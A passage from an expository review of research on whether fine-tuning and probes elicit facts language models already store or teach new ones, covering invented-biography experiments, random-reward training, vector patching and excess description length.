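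A small flaw in the data can change the result. In an early version of the birthday set, a few names appeared more than once with different years, and fine-tuning seemed to recover the birthdays after unlearning. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. It isn't obvious why so few duplicates had such a large effect.

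The same design would suit ordinary probing. A tester could fine-tune an unmodified model on the years of some events and test it on the years of others, with answer options that are close together. Any improvement would then most likely come from elicitation or better handling of the question format. The main obstacle is finding enough independent facts, which relations like *continent* and *native language* can't provide.

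### Training with rewards that carry no answers

Fine-tuning usually shows the model correct answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a probe that leaves them out. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses to a question and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Normally a program rewards correct responses, but in this probe a coin toss decides each reward.

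They prove that the reward then carries no information about correctness:

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

R is the reward, C is whether the response is correct, H is the training so far and X is the question. If a model still improves, it can't have learned the answers from the reward.

Some models did improve. The developers of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights, had saved successive versions of it during its original training, and the researchers trained these further. On arithmetic word problems, the version from the end of the main pretraining stage gained 4.3 points on average. A version saved shortly afterwards, early in a stage with more task-focused data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average, with four of the eight runs ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was unstable across twelve versions from that later stage, with average changes ranging from a loss of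 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than ten.

None of the study's tasks tests factual recall. The models did arithmetic, wrote short Python programs and answered questions such as where someone's teacher lives. These questions test reading, because the people and cities are invented and the prompt contains all the necessary facts. Recalling where Dante was born is different because a model can't calculate the answer or find it in the prompt. Better arithmetic after random rewards therefore doesn't show that the same training would help a model recall stored facts.

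Random rewards can also change more than a model's ability to solve a problem. In the arithmetic experiments, 15 runs ended with at least half of the answers correct under a lenient rule that accepted the number in various formats. All 15 scored below half under a strict rule that required the answer on a separate line in the requested format, and one that had scored 89.5% under the lenient rule scored 0.0%. Some untrained models answered the question and then wrote another, and the lenient rule could pick up a number from the wrong one. When the researchers ignored everything after the first answer, one version of OLMo-3 rose from 15.5% to 53% without any training. Learning when to stop could therefore account for some of the gains.

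The prompt can supply information as well. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. One run's score still rose from about 20% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The coin tosses were uninformative in both cases, so the instruction must have contributed to the gain, perhaps by prompting the model to practise writing solutions.

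Choosing the best run by its test score leaks information about the correct answers. With eight runs, the choice can convey at most three bits, but according to the paper, even one bit can separate a perfect model from a poor one. The average over all runs is a fairer measure.

On factual questions, random rewards would prevent the model from learning the answers or their frequencies from labelled training data, but they could still strengthen its existing biases. If a model gives Paris as the birthplace of most French people, many of the responses that happen to earn a reward will also say "Paris", and training could make that answer even more common. The model's score would then rise on a test with many people born in Paris, even if it recalled no more birthplaces. A tester could check for this by using a test in which each answer is correct equally often, and by asking about invented people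 before and after training.

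## Experiments in which researchers control what the model learned

Gekhman and colleagues collected 170 answers to each question to estimate what a model knew before fine-tuning, but a lucky guess could still count as knowledge. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by teaching the model invented facts, such as the birthplace of an invented person, which it cannot already know. They then know which facts the weights could hold before the probe, how often the model encountered each one, and in what wording.

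Researchers can also make the facts independent, as Deeb and Roger did with random birth years, so that training a probe on some people can't teach it the answers for others. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses invented biographies partly because independent facts separate recall from abilities such as reasoning.

### One hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning on questions lets a model recall facts it has learned only from prose. They invented 100,000 people and randomly picked a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer for each. A sixth detail, the city where the person worked, depended on the employer. Each person's biography had six sentences, one per detail, and began with a sentence like "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

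The researchers trained a network with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights only on these biographies, until it could reproduce the details almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half.

| Biographies per person in pretraining | Accuracy on the other half |
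|---|---|
| One, with the details in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five in different wording, with the details in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five in different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

The score of 96.6% is very good evidence of elicitation, because the fine-tuning questions contained nothing about the people in the test and guessing would rarely succeed. Always guessing New York, the most common work city, would be right 13.7% of the time, and every other detail has at least 100 equally likely values.

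The score of 9.7% is harder to interpret, because the network could recite these people's biographies too. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and got 33% of them right. Those answers contribute 5.5 points to the average over six details, and always answering "New York" for the work city would add another 2.3. Fine-tuning brought out almost no knowledge of the other details. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a network with 682 million weights, showed it every biography 1,350 times and varied the fine-tuning settings, but it failed too.

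Whether the weights held these facts depends on what counts as a prompt. The network output Anya's employer when prompted with her biography up to the employer's name, but not when prompted with a question that identified her only by name.

### Where the network stored the details

To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the network's internal vectors at several points in a biography. When each person had one biography, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared, when its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. When each person had five varied biographies, its predictions were almost always correct even before any of the details had appeared.

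When each person had a single biography, the network apparently learned to predict the employer from the details before it rather than from the name. This works well for reciting a fixed text. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, so a date and a city together usually identify one person among 100,000. But a question that gives only the name lacks these clues. When the details come in varying orders, the network can't rely on any particular detail appearing first, and the name becomes the most useful clue.

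Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the network only a person's name and trained a classifier on the resulting vector. The classifier's accuracy closely tracked that of the fine-tuned network across the different sets of biographies. Fine-tuning seems to elicit a fact easily when the network has tied that fact directly to the person's name.

The timing of the questions also mattered. In another experiment, the network saw the questions about half of the people during pretraining, mixed in with everyone's biographies. It then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even though each person had only one biography. The questions in the training text could not have supplied these answers, but they had apparently changed how the network stored what it read. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. The amount of practice was extreme, since questions made up about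 four-fifths of the training text.

Other people's biographies could have a similar effect. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the extra text apparently had to resemble the biographies.

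They also tested a network that, like BERT, learns by filling in hidden words. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other details, even with varied biographies. They suggest that such a network learns to predict a hidden word from the word most closely associated with it. In "Bellevue, WA", for instance, the state is a better clue to the city than the person's name is. LAMA uses only single-token answers, and the failures were mostly on answers of several connected words, so this result doesn't show that BERT's LAMA scores missed most of what it had stored.

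*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) uses invented biographies to study whether a model that seems to have forgotten facts has lost them. The study pretrains a model on biographies of 100,000 people, then trains it on a task that requires no new facts, and then on a task about people it has never encountered. This sequence separates learning how to do a task from learning the facts it requires, whereas ordinary fine-tuning data mixes the two.

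### Fine-tuning on a single fact

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, cut the probe's training data much further. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 100 invented facts for each of five relations. To teach it that Cody Ross was Gene Finley's mother, they put a meaningless token between the two names instead of words about mothers. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the same facts in ordinary wording, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

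These are the results for the relation between books and authors.

| Passes through the 100 facts | Accuracy with the meaningless token | Facts used in fine-tuning | Accuracy with the fine-tuning prompt | Accuracy with new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 50 | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 50 | 94% | 89% |
| 20 | 100% | 50 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 76% |

The last row is the most informative because the model couldn't have learned who wrote the other 99 books from one book and its author. The fine-tuning must have taught it what the question meant, and the answers must have come from the earlier memorisation. The first row supports this, because when the model had memorised only about half of the facts, it still scored low after fine-tuning on 50 of them.

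The fine-tuning probably contributed less than these scores suggest. Across all five relations, the model already got 36% right with ordinary wordings before any fine-tuning. The scoring was also lenient, counting an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. But Wu and colleagues found no similar improvement with prompts about unrelated relations, so the model had not simply learned to produce the memorised name after every subject.

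### Practising the question before learning the facts

In these experiments, researchers fine-tuned the model after it had learned the facts. Jang and colleagues instead fine-tuned their model to answer questions before it learned the facts.

They used Pythia-410M, a next-word model with 410 million weights that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. They invented 2,000 countries with capitals and trained two copies of the model in two stages:

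1. Both copies learned the capitals of the same 1,000 countries. One copy, the unpractised model, saw them only as statements like "The capital of A is B." The other, the practised model, also saw them in four more forms: a label and answer ("Capital of A: B"), a question, a dialogue and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B").
2. Both copies then received identical training on the other 1,000 countries, with every capital in a statement.

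Jang and colleagues tested both models on 300 of the countries from the second stage. They repeated the whole experiment eight times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

| Request | Unpractised model | Practised model |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
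| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Judging by the first row, both models had learned the new capitals about equally well, and a closer comparison of the probabilities they assigned to the correct answers found no clear difference. Yet the unpractised model never produced the right capital when the request looked like an entry in a list. Training it four times as long on the statements did not help. Replacing the colon at the end of the list-style request with "is" raised its accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%.

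The practice can't have supplied the missing answers, because it ended before the second stage began and involved different countries and capitals. The second stage was the same for both models, so the practice must have caused the difference.

Knowing what kind of answer to give can't explain the result either. Examples in a prompt had helped BERT mainly by showing what kind of answer was wanted, and practice with lists could have taught Pythia to expect a capital after a colon. But Jang and colleagues also ranked only the 2,000 capitals against one another, so knowing to answer with a capital gave no advantage. The unpractised model still did far worse with the list form than with the statement. In two further sets of invented countries, the practised model scored 97.4 and 88.7 points higher on this measure.

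The practice helped mainly with similar requests and did not make the model good at answering questions in general. The list form improved, but it adds only a dash to "Capital of X:", which the model had seen in practice. The two forms that share no pair of neighbouring tokens with the practised ones, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved much less, and accuracy on one paraphrase fell.

### What the practice has to contain

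Jang and colleagues then varied the facts used for practice, again before identical training on the new capitals.

| Earlier practice | - Capital of X: | The capital of X: | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Other countries, with their capitals swapped | 63.9% | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| Currencies | 90.0% | 98.7% | 94.4% |
| Other countries, with the right capitals | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.5% |

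Practice with wrong capitals therefore still helped a lot. It helped less than practice with the right ones, but Jang and colleagues used only one form of request for it instead of five, so the gap may have little to do with the errors. The countries are also invented, so a swapped capital is wrong only according to the researchers' list, and the model probably had no way to distinguish it from a correct one.

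The currency result is stronger evidence of transfer. Learning which country uses which currency can't help a model name a capital, but answering requests about currencies taught it to answer the same kinds of request about capitals. This supports treating gains on untrained relations as a sign of elicitation, as in the fine-tuning experiments by Fichtel and colleagues and by Gekhman and colleagues.

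Practice can also happen while the model is learning the facts, as in an ordinary fine-tuned probe. When Jang and colleagues wrote 1% of the new capitals in the five forms and the rest only as statements, accuracy with the list form rose from 0.0% to 12.2% on capitals that had appeared only as statements. It reached 38.1% when they wrote 5% of the capitals in the five forms, and 74.4% when they wrote 20%. Rewording 5% of the capitals as other statements had almost no effect, so the examples had to resemble the test's requests.

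### Replacing one vector

The unpractised model might have stored the new capitals in a way that made them unreachable from a list. Jang and colleagues tested this by changing the model's internal computation but not its weights.

At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token in the prompt. The vector for the last token before the answer strongly affects which word comes next. Jang and colleagues ran the unpractised model on "The capital of X is" and recorded this vector at an early layer. They then ran the model on "- Capital of X:" and put the recorded vector in the same position, which raised accuracy on this list form from 0.0% to 96.3%. A random vector of the same length had no effect, and neither did replacing the vector for the country's name. Putting a vector from the list form into the statement lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

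The correct capital must have come from the model's weights and the country's name, which was still in the prompt, rather than from the recorded vector. That vector came from a prompt the model could answer, so it might have contained the capital. But a vector from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, and one from a prompt about a country's currency reached 94.6%. Any answer these two vectors carried would have been wrong.

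Most of the effect came from a single direction, a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers in the vector. Jang and colleagues calculated it by comparing prompts ending in "is" with prompts ending in a colon. These prompts used "The value of X" and didn't mention capitals. Adding this direction to the list form raised accuracy to 92.1%.

They also shifted the vector while the model was learning the new capitals, then tested the model without any shift. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, while shifts in random directions raised it only to 10.0%. So besides learning to read the requests, the practised model may also have stored the new facts differently in the second stage. Either way, the unpractised model had stored them too. A tester who used only the list form would have concluded that the unpractised model had learned none of the 300 capitals.

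### Paris, crab and Munich, crab

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) built a test in which every correct answer should depend on both what the model had already learned and what it learned from its new training.

The researchers started with ordinary relations, such as the one between places and continents, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model on some of the places and their new labels without mentioning continents. To avoid teaching false statements about the world, they presented the labels as details from a novel in which every entry in a book has an animal as its emblem. They tested whether a model that learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab would also give Munich a crab.

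In symbols, the correct label for a subject s is

label(s) = π(e(s))

where e(s) is the subject's original answer, such as Europe for Munich, and π is the random assignment of animals to answers. The model could have learned e in pretraining, but it can learn π only from the fine-tuning data.

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, learning one word's random tag didn't help predict another's. Here, subjects with the same original answer share a label, so a model can label unseen subjects correctly if it already groups subjects by that answer.

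Mehri and Schütze tested eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations, including 53 from a larger version of BEAR. Every relation had at least five possible answers. After 20 passes over the training data, each model gave the right label for all of its training subjects. They then tested each model on unseen subjects with a new wording, restricted its answers to the labels for that relation, and counted every label equally in the score.

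They compared the results with two measurements made before fine-tuning:

1. *Recall* is how often the model picks the right original answer, such as "Europe" after "Paris is located in".
2. *Linear readability* is how well a simple classifier can predict the original answer from the vector the model computes for the subject. The classifier uses only weighted sums of the vector's numbers, after compressing them to 16, and the test subjects are ones it was not trained on. Mehri and Schütze subtract the score for always giving the most common answer.

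For each model, they then calculated the correlation across the 70 relations between these measurements and accuracy on unseen subjects. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Predictor of accuracy on unseen subjects | Correlation, range over eleven models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, adjusted for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
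| Linear readability, adjusted for four factors | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, adjusted for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four factors are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large public collection of text. The choice of labels made little difference. Using 13 other kinds of word instead of animals gave correlations between 0.91 and 0.93 on one of the smaller models.

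The errors followed a similar pattern. A model that gives Munich the label "zebra" has in effect put Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 wrong labels back into the answers they implied. Of these answers, 21.5% were among the classifier's three highest-ranked, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. For the three answers the model itself had ranked highest before fine-tuning, the figures were 11.5% without shuffling and 7.3% with it.

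These results fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that fine-tuning brings out what a simple classifier can read from a person's name. But Mehri and Schütze did not change how readable a relation was, so the correlations don't prove that readability caused the better results. Clues in names could improve both readability and results, for example if a classifier and a fine-tuned model both learn that places with similar endings are often in the same region. The comparison may also understate recall, because they measured it with a single prompt per relation. Jang and colleagues' unpractised model shows how much a single prompt can miss.

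### Answers that need both elicitation and teaching

If a model in this experiment answers "crab" for Munich, it is combining a label it learned in fine-tuning with a grouping of cities it already held. The researchers made up the fact, so the model did not hold it before fine-tuning, and by that standard the fine-tuning taught it. But the fine-tuning data never mentioned Munich, and someone who knew no geography could not tell from it that Munich belongs with Paris rather than Tokyo. If the model lacked either the label or the grouping, it would have to guess.

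A correct answer can depend on both elicited and taught information, so it makes more sense to ask whether each piece of information was elicited or taught than to ask this about the answer as a whole.

This creates a problem for the random-model baseline. A network with random weights has no basis for grouping Munich with Paris, so it should do little better than chance on unseen subjects, unless their names share useful tokens. Subtracting its score would then attribute nearly all of the pretrained model's correct answers to recall, although the model cannot have recalled any of the labels. Mehri and Schütze report no test on a network with random weights, so this inference from their design still needs testing.

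Balancing the answers or removing the test subjects from the training data would not reveal the problem either, because Mehri and Schütze already count every label equally and use only unseen subjects.

The same thing can happen with real facts. In an example from Mehri and Schütze, the pretraining text states that Mary grew up in France, attended French schools and wrote books in French, but never gives her native language. Training a probe on other people's native languages could teach the model to answer "French" for people it groups with Mary. The answer for Mary would probably be right, and the benchmark would count it as a stored fact, even though the model had inferred it from other stored facts. The model might make the same inference from a manual prompt, without any training facts.

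The relabelled relations don't show how often this happens in ordinary probes. A model may group Munich with Paris because it stored the fact that Munich is in Europe, or because it associates both cities with trains, cathedrals and football clubs. With real labels, either could produce a correct answer. The weaker correlation with recall suggests that being able to state the original facts differs from having a grouping that new training can use.

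### How closely this resembles ordinary pretraining

The more control researchers have over the facts, the less the training usually resembles ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network with 124 million weights only on biographies, repeating them about 540 times. Ordinary pretraining uses a vast range of text, in which famous people appear in thousands of different sentences and obscure people in only a few.

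*How do language models learn facts?* argues that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts in similar ways to large language models, citing earlier studies of both. That supports applying the explanation, but not the exact percentages, to larger models. A score of 9.7% is probably close to a worst case, since real text rarely gives the same details in the same order for everyone. The celebrity experiment also suggests that varied text about some people can make facts about others easier to retrieve.

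To check whether their results depended on artificial sentences, Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model, Llama, rewrite the biographies in a more natural style. Adding celebrities still raised accuracy on the other people, from 10.0% to 76.3%.

Jang and colleagues used models that had already learned from ordinary text. For the list form, the effect of practice varied with the model.

| Model | Unpractised | Practised |
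|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.0% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.3% | 99.7% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B had presumably learned more about answering such requests in its original pretraining. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, or models trained to follow instructions, may depend less on extra practice. Most current assistants would therefore probably not fail completely on a simple list, though they may still fail on less familiar forms.

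Invented facts also leave out much of what made LAMA difficult to interpret. With random birthplaces, there is no common answer like Antarctica to learn, and a person's name is no clue to the city. These experiments show that training on other facts can elicit stored ones without supplying the answers, but they can't show how much of OptiPrompt's gain on LAMA came from this.

Mehri and Schütze's design is closer to ordinary pretraining in that the groupings come from real text and some of the models are fairly large. But this means the researchers have to estimate what each model had learned before fine-tuning, as Gekhman and colleagues did. The new labels are also less natural than the groupings, because they showed each model every training subject with its label 80 times.

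## Measuring how much information training supplies

In the rote-learning experiments, fine-tuning on one book and its author was enough to bring out most of the other authors a model had memorised, and the small size of the training set was evidence of recall. Donoway and colleagues turned this reasoning into a measurement in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a theoretical paper from January 2026. They ask whether training improved a model's predictions and how many bits of useful information the model had to take from the training data to improve them.

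### Sending the answers one at a time

If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its *log loss* on that question is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit when p is one half, 3 bits when p is one eighth, and 0 when the model is certain of the correct answer. OptiPrompt's training minimised the same quantity in a different unit.

The loss is also the length of a message. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has a list of questions and their correct answers (labels), and Bob, who has only the questions. Both have identical copies of a pretrained model and have agreed on every detail of how to train it.

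1. Both run the model on the first question.
2. Alice sends the label in a code that is shorter for answers the model finds more probable. This takes about −log₂ p bits.
3. Both train their copies on that label, so the copies stay identical.
4. They go on to the next question with the updated model.

This procedure is called *prequential coding*. Once Bob has all the labels, he can train on them again as often as Alice did, without receiving anything more, and end up with her final model.

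Some of the message would have been necessary even if Bob had started with the final model, because that model is still unsure of some answers. *Excess description length* (EDL) is what remains after subtracting this part:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L(θ*) is the final model's average loss on test questions. On a graph of the loss during the first pass through the data, EDL is the area between the curve and the final test loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly interprets the area above the final loss as the bits used to describe the final model.

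### An example with 100 labels

In a hypothetical test, each question has eight possible answers. A model with no preference gives each answer a probability of one eighth, so its loss is 3 bits per question. After training on 100 labels, its loss is 0.5 bits per question, which corresponds to a probability of about 71% for the correct answer.

A fast learner's loss might fall evenly from 3 bits to 0.5 over the first ten labels and then stay level. The area between the loss curve and the final loss is a triangle, so the EDL is about ½ × 10 × 2.5 = 12.5 bits. If a slow learner's loss falls evenly between the same values over all 100 labels, its EDL is about ½ × 100 × 2.5 = 125 bits. A test at the end would not distinguish the two learners because their final losses are the same.

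The fast learner looks more like elicitation. It reached its final level after 10 of the 100 labels, probably because it already held most of the answers and only had to learn what the questions required. The slow learner improved until the last label, as we would expect if it was learning the subject piece by piece.

Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation from teaching by how EDL per label changes with the size of the training set, since no fixed number of bits separates the two. The table applies this test to the two learners, assuming training stops after one pass.

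| Training labels | Fast learner, EDL | Per label | Slow learner, EDL | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 bits | 1.25 | 1.25 bits | 0.125 |
| 50 | 12.5 bits | 0.25 | 31.25 bits | 0.625 |
| 100 | 12.5 bits | 0.125 | 125 bits | 1.25 |

According to the paper, EDL per label falls steadily when training elicits an ability and may rise at first when training teaches one. But the fast learner's figure would also rise at first if the tester included training sets of fewer than ten labels. With five labels, it would be about 0.6 bits per label. The pattern therefore depends on which training-set sizes the tester tries.

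### Toy cases that bear on facts

Donoway and colleagues present several simplified cases as illustrations rather than models of real networks. They don't apply these cases to factual probes, so the factual examples here are invented.

**Random labels.** Suppose each of 100 people was born in one of eight cities, picked at random. Each label takes 3 bits to encode, for a total of 300 bits. Knowing them doesn't help predict anyone else's birthplace, so the loss on new people stays at 3 bits per person. The EDL is therefore 300 − 100 × 3 = 0, even though the model may have memorised all 100 birthplaces.

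EDL can be negative. If memorising makes the model overconfident about new people and raises its test loss to 4 bits, the EDL is −100 bits. The paper proves that EDL is not negative on average, assuming that training doesn't systematically worsen predictions on new examples. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption can fail for facts, since long training on unknown facts lowered accuracy on other questions. Stopping training when performance on a separate set of questions peaks reduces the problem.

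A model might have stored both the birth year and the Nobel Prize year of 100 physicists. A prompt that gives only a name doesn't specify which year the tester wants, so the model assigns each a probability of one half. Encoding the first label therefore takes 1 bit. Every later answer is right, so the EDL is 1 bit, and the model's accuracy on new names rises from about 50% to 100%. This is close to pure elicitation, because the label identifies the question but supplies none of the other physicists' years.

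The paper also claims that one example can add at most log₂ k bits to EDL, where k is the number of possible labels, but this holds only on average. If just one of eight equally likely rules predicts the label "yes", the model gives "yes" a probability of one eighth, so encoding that label takes 3 bits, even though the limit for two labels, "yes" and "no", would be 1 bit.

**Rare inputs.** A rule that saves 2 bits per question but applies to only one of 41 equally common relations lowers the average loss by about 0.05 bits. Replacing the faulty *citizenship* template would barely change an EDL calculated over all of LAMA. Testers can avoid this by calculating EDL for each relation separately.

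**Many separate pieces.** Another case shows why EDL per label can rise during teaching. Imagine a *manufacturer* relation with K equally common brands, where the model has to see each brand name once before it can recognise that brand's products. Let learning a brand save Δ bits on each later question about it. After n labels, the expected EDL is approximately

EDL = K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

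With 100 brands and a saving of 3 bits, this gives an EDL of 27 bits after 50 labels, about 160 after 179 and nearly 300 after 1,000. EDL per label rises from 0.5 bits to a peak of 0.9 and then falls to 0.3. Here the measure would correctly indicate teaching, because the links between names and brands come from the training facts.

Models often learn the format of an answer faster than its content, so the first few labels can produce a burst of EDL that has little to do with the content. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format beforehand.

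Scoring only the answer isn't enough for facts, because a type cue also changes the answer's probability. In the earlier invented example about Ugo Tarelli, solved examples raised the probability of "Turin" from 12% to 36%, which saves about 1.6 bits, even though Turin was already the most probable city. If the tester counts only the three cities listed there, Turin has 44% of their combined probability both before and after, so the saving disappears.

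### Tests on real models

*Bits That Count*, the companion empirical paper from 2026, measured EDL in models of several families and sizes on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits of information could unlock a large part of its best performance, and in many cases a single example supplied them. Teaching a model an ability it lacked to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

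The models in the theoretical paper included versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion weights and of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion. In one experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill that a later task required, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. This reduced the information needed for the later task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the results changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. This experiment is the strongest evidence for the measure, because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill beforehand. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero.

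Donoway and colleagues also divided EDL by the number of trained weights. Methods that train only a small set of weights began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit for teaching. They say they don't yet have a theoretical explanation for these thresholds.

Another way to limit the information supplied is to train very few parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters and reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, which can't contain the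 answers to a whole test, so the model must have had most of the ability already. The method worked less well with smaller models or without reinforcement learning.

This argument is weaker for facts. Naming one of LAMA's roughly 21,000 candidate tokens takes about 14.4 bits, so 208 bits are enough to specify the most common answer for 14 relations.

### How well the measure fits factual probes

Science questions are the closest of the companion paper's tasks to factual recall, but they can also require reasoning. Applying EDL to a probe like LAMA raises several problems.

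EDL leaves out most facts learned by rote. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, each birth city was one of 200 and took about 7.6 bits to specify, so the birthplaces of 100,000 people amount to about 760,000 bits. When a network memorizes them, only the list of possible cities helps it predict where a new person was born, so the birthplaces add almost nothing to EDL.

Other measures count such facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much training data a small set of added weights retains while the original model stays fixed, and found a couple of bits per trained parameter.

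The omission matters little for a probe scored on held-out facts, because memorising unrelated training facts can't raise that score. It matters more when the test repeats training questions, or when the tester wants to know whether fine-tuning added facts to the weights. In those cases, an EDL near zero would not show that the model learned nothing from training.

A more serious problem for LAMA is that a model can learn a majority answer from very little information. Suppose a relation has seven possible answers, and one of them is right for 72% of subjects. A model that starts with no preference has a loss of 2.8 bits per question. Once it has learned how common the majority answer is, its loss falls to about 1.6 bits, even if it knows nothing about any particular subject. If this takes ten labels, the EDL is about 6 bits, and accuracy rises from 14% to 72%. The training data supplied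 the answer, but such a large gain from so little information looks like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL doesn't show how a model improved its predictions. A test in which each answer is equally common would remove this shortcut.

EDL also depends on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues compare two runs whose learning rates, which set the size of each update, differ by a factor of ten. The slower run can reach the same final loss with a much higher EDL, so the fast and slow learners in the example could be the same model trained at two speeds. They regard this as a real difference in how efficiently the two runs use data, and recommend keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing models. That is reasonable, but a learning rate that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model would then learn more slowly and seem to need more teaching.

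The order of the examples can also affect a single measurement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses prequential coding to test whether a model's internal features predict its answers, and averages the results over ten random orders.

The measure would be easiest to interpret with facts that can't be inferred from one another. Zhong and colleagues found that LAMA doesn't provide such facts. If the test loss on them fell far below what the answer options and their frequencies could explain, the model must have already stored the answers, and EDL would measure how much information it took to bring them out.

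A literature search found no study that had applied EDL to a factual benchmark. The nearest precedent is *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), which used description length to choose prompts for LAMA-UHN from about 12 candidates per relation, taken from LAMA and LPAQA. The chosen prompts did only slightly better than randomly chosen ones and far worse than the best. The study did not use description length to separate elicitation from teaching. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* comes closer to that question, but it measures how fast a model gains and loses facts rather than how many bits it absorbs.

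The measure would need some further work to cover solved examples in a prompt, because they leave the weights unchanged. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) is a possible starting point, since it describes learning from a prompt and by fine-tuning in terms of the same kind of sequential code.

A first experiment on facts could use a control from Deeb and Roger, who fine-tuned a model that had never learned the birthdays they invented. A tester could train that model and one that had learned the birthdays on the same questions, tuning the learning rate for each, and measure EDL and the fall in test loss. The results for the model that had never learned the birthdays would show how much both models could gain from the format and the common answers alone.

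## Whether a probe score is a lower bound or an overestimate

A probe's score is too low if it misses facts that the model holds, and too high if it credits the model with facts it doesn't hold. One equation covers both errors:

score = k × e + (1 − k) × g

Here k is the share of test facts that the model's weights hold, e is the chance that the probe retrieves a fact the model holds, and g is the chance of a correct answer when the model doesn't hold the fact. g includes correct guesses based on common objects, subjects' names or type cues.

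### When the score stays below k

Rearranging the equation shows that the score is below k when

(1 − k) × g < k × (1 − e)

A model can answer some questions correctly without holding the fact, which raises its probe score. The probe can also miss facts the model does hold, which lowers the score. The score is therefore a lower bound on the share of facts the model holds only when missed facts outnumber lucky answers.

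Suppose a model stores 40 of every 100 test facts. A manual prompt retrieves 70% of those 40 and gets 5% of the other 60 right by luck, so the score is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.31. The score is below 0.40 because the prompt misses 12 stored facts and gains only 3 lucky answers.

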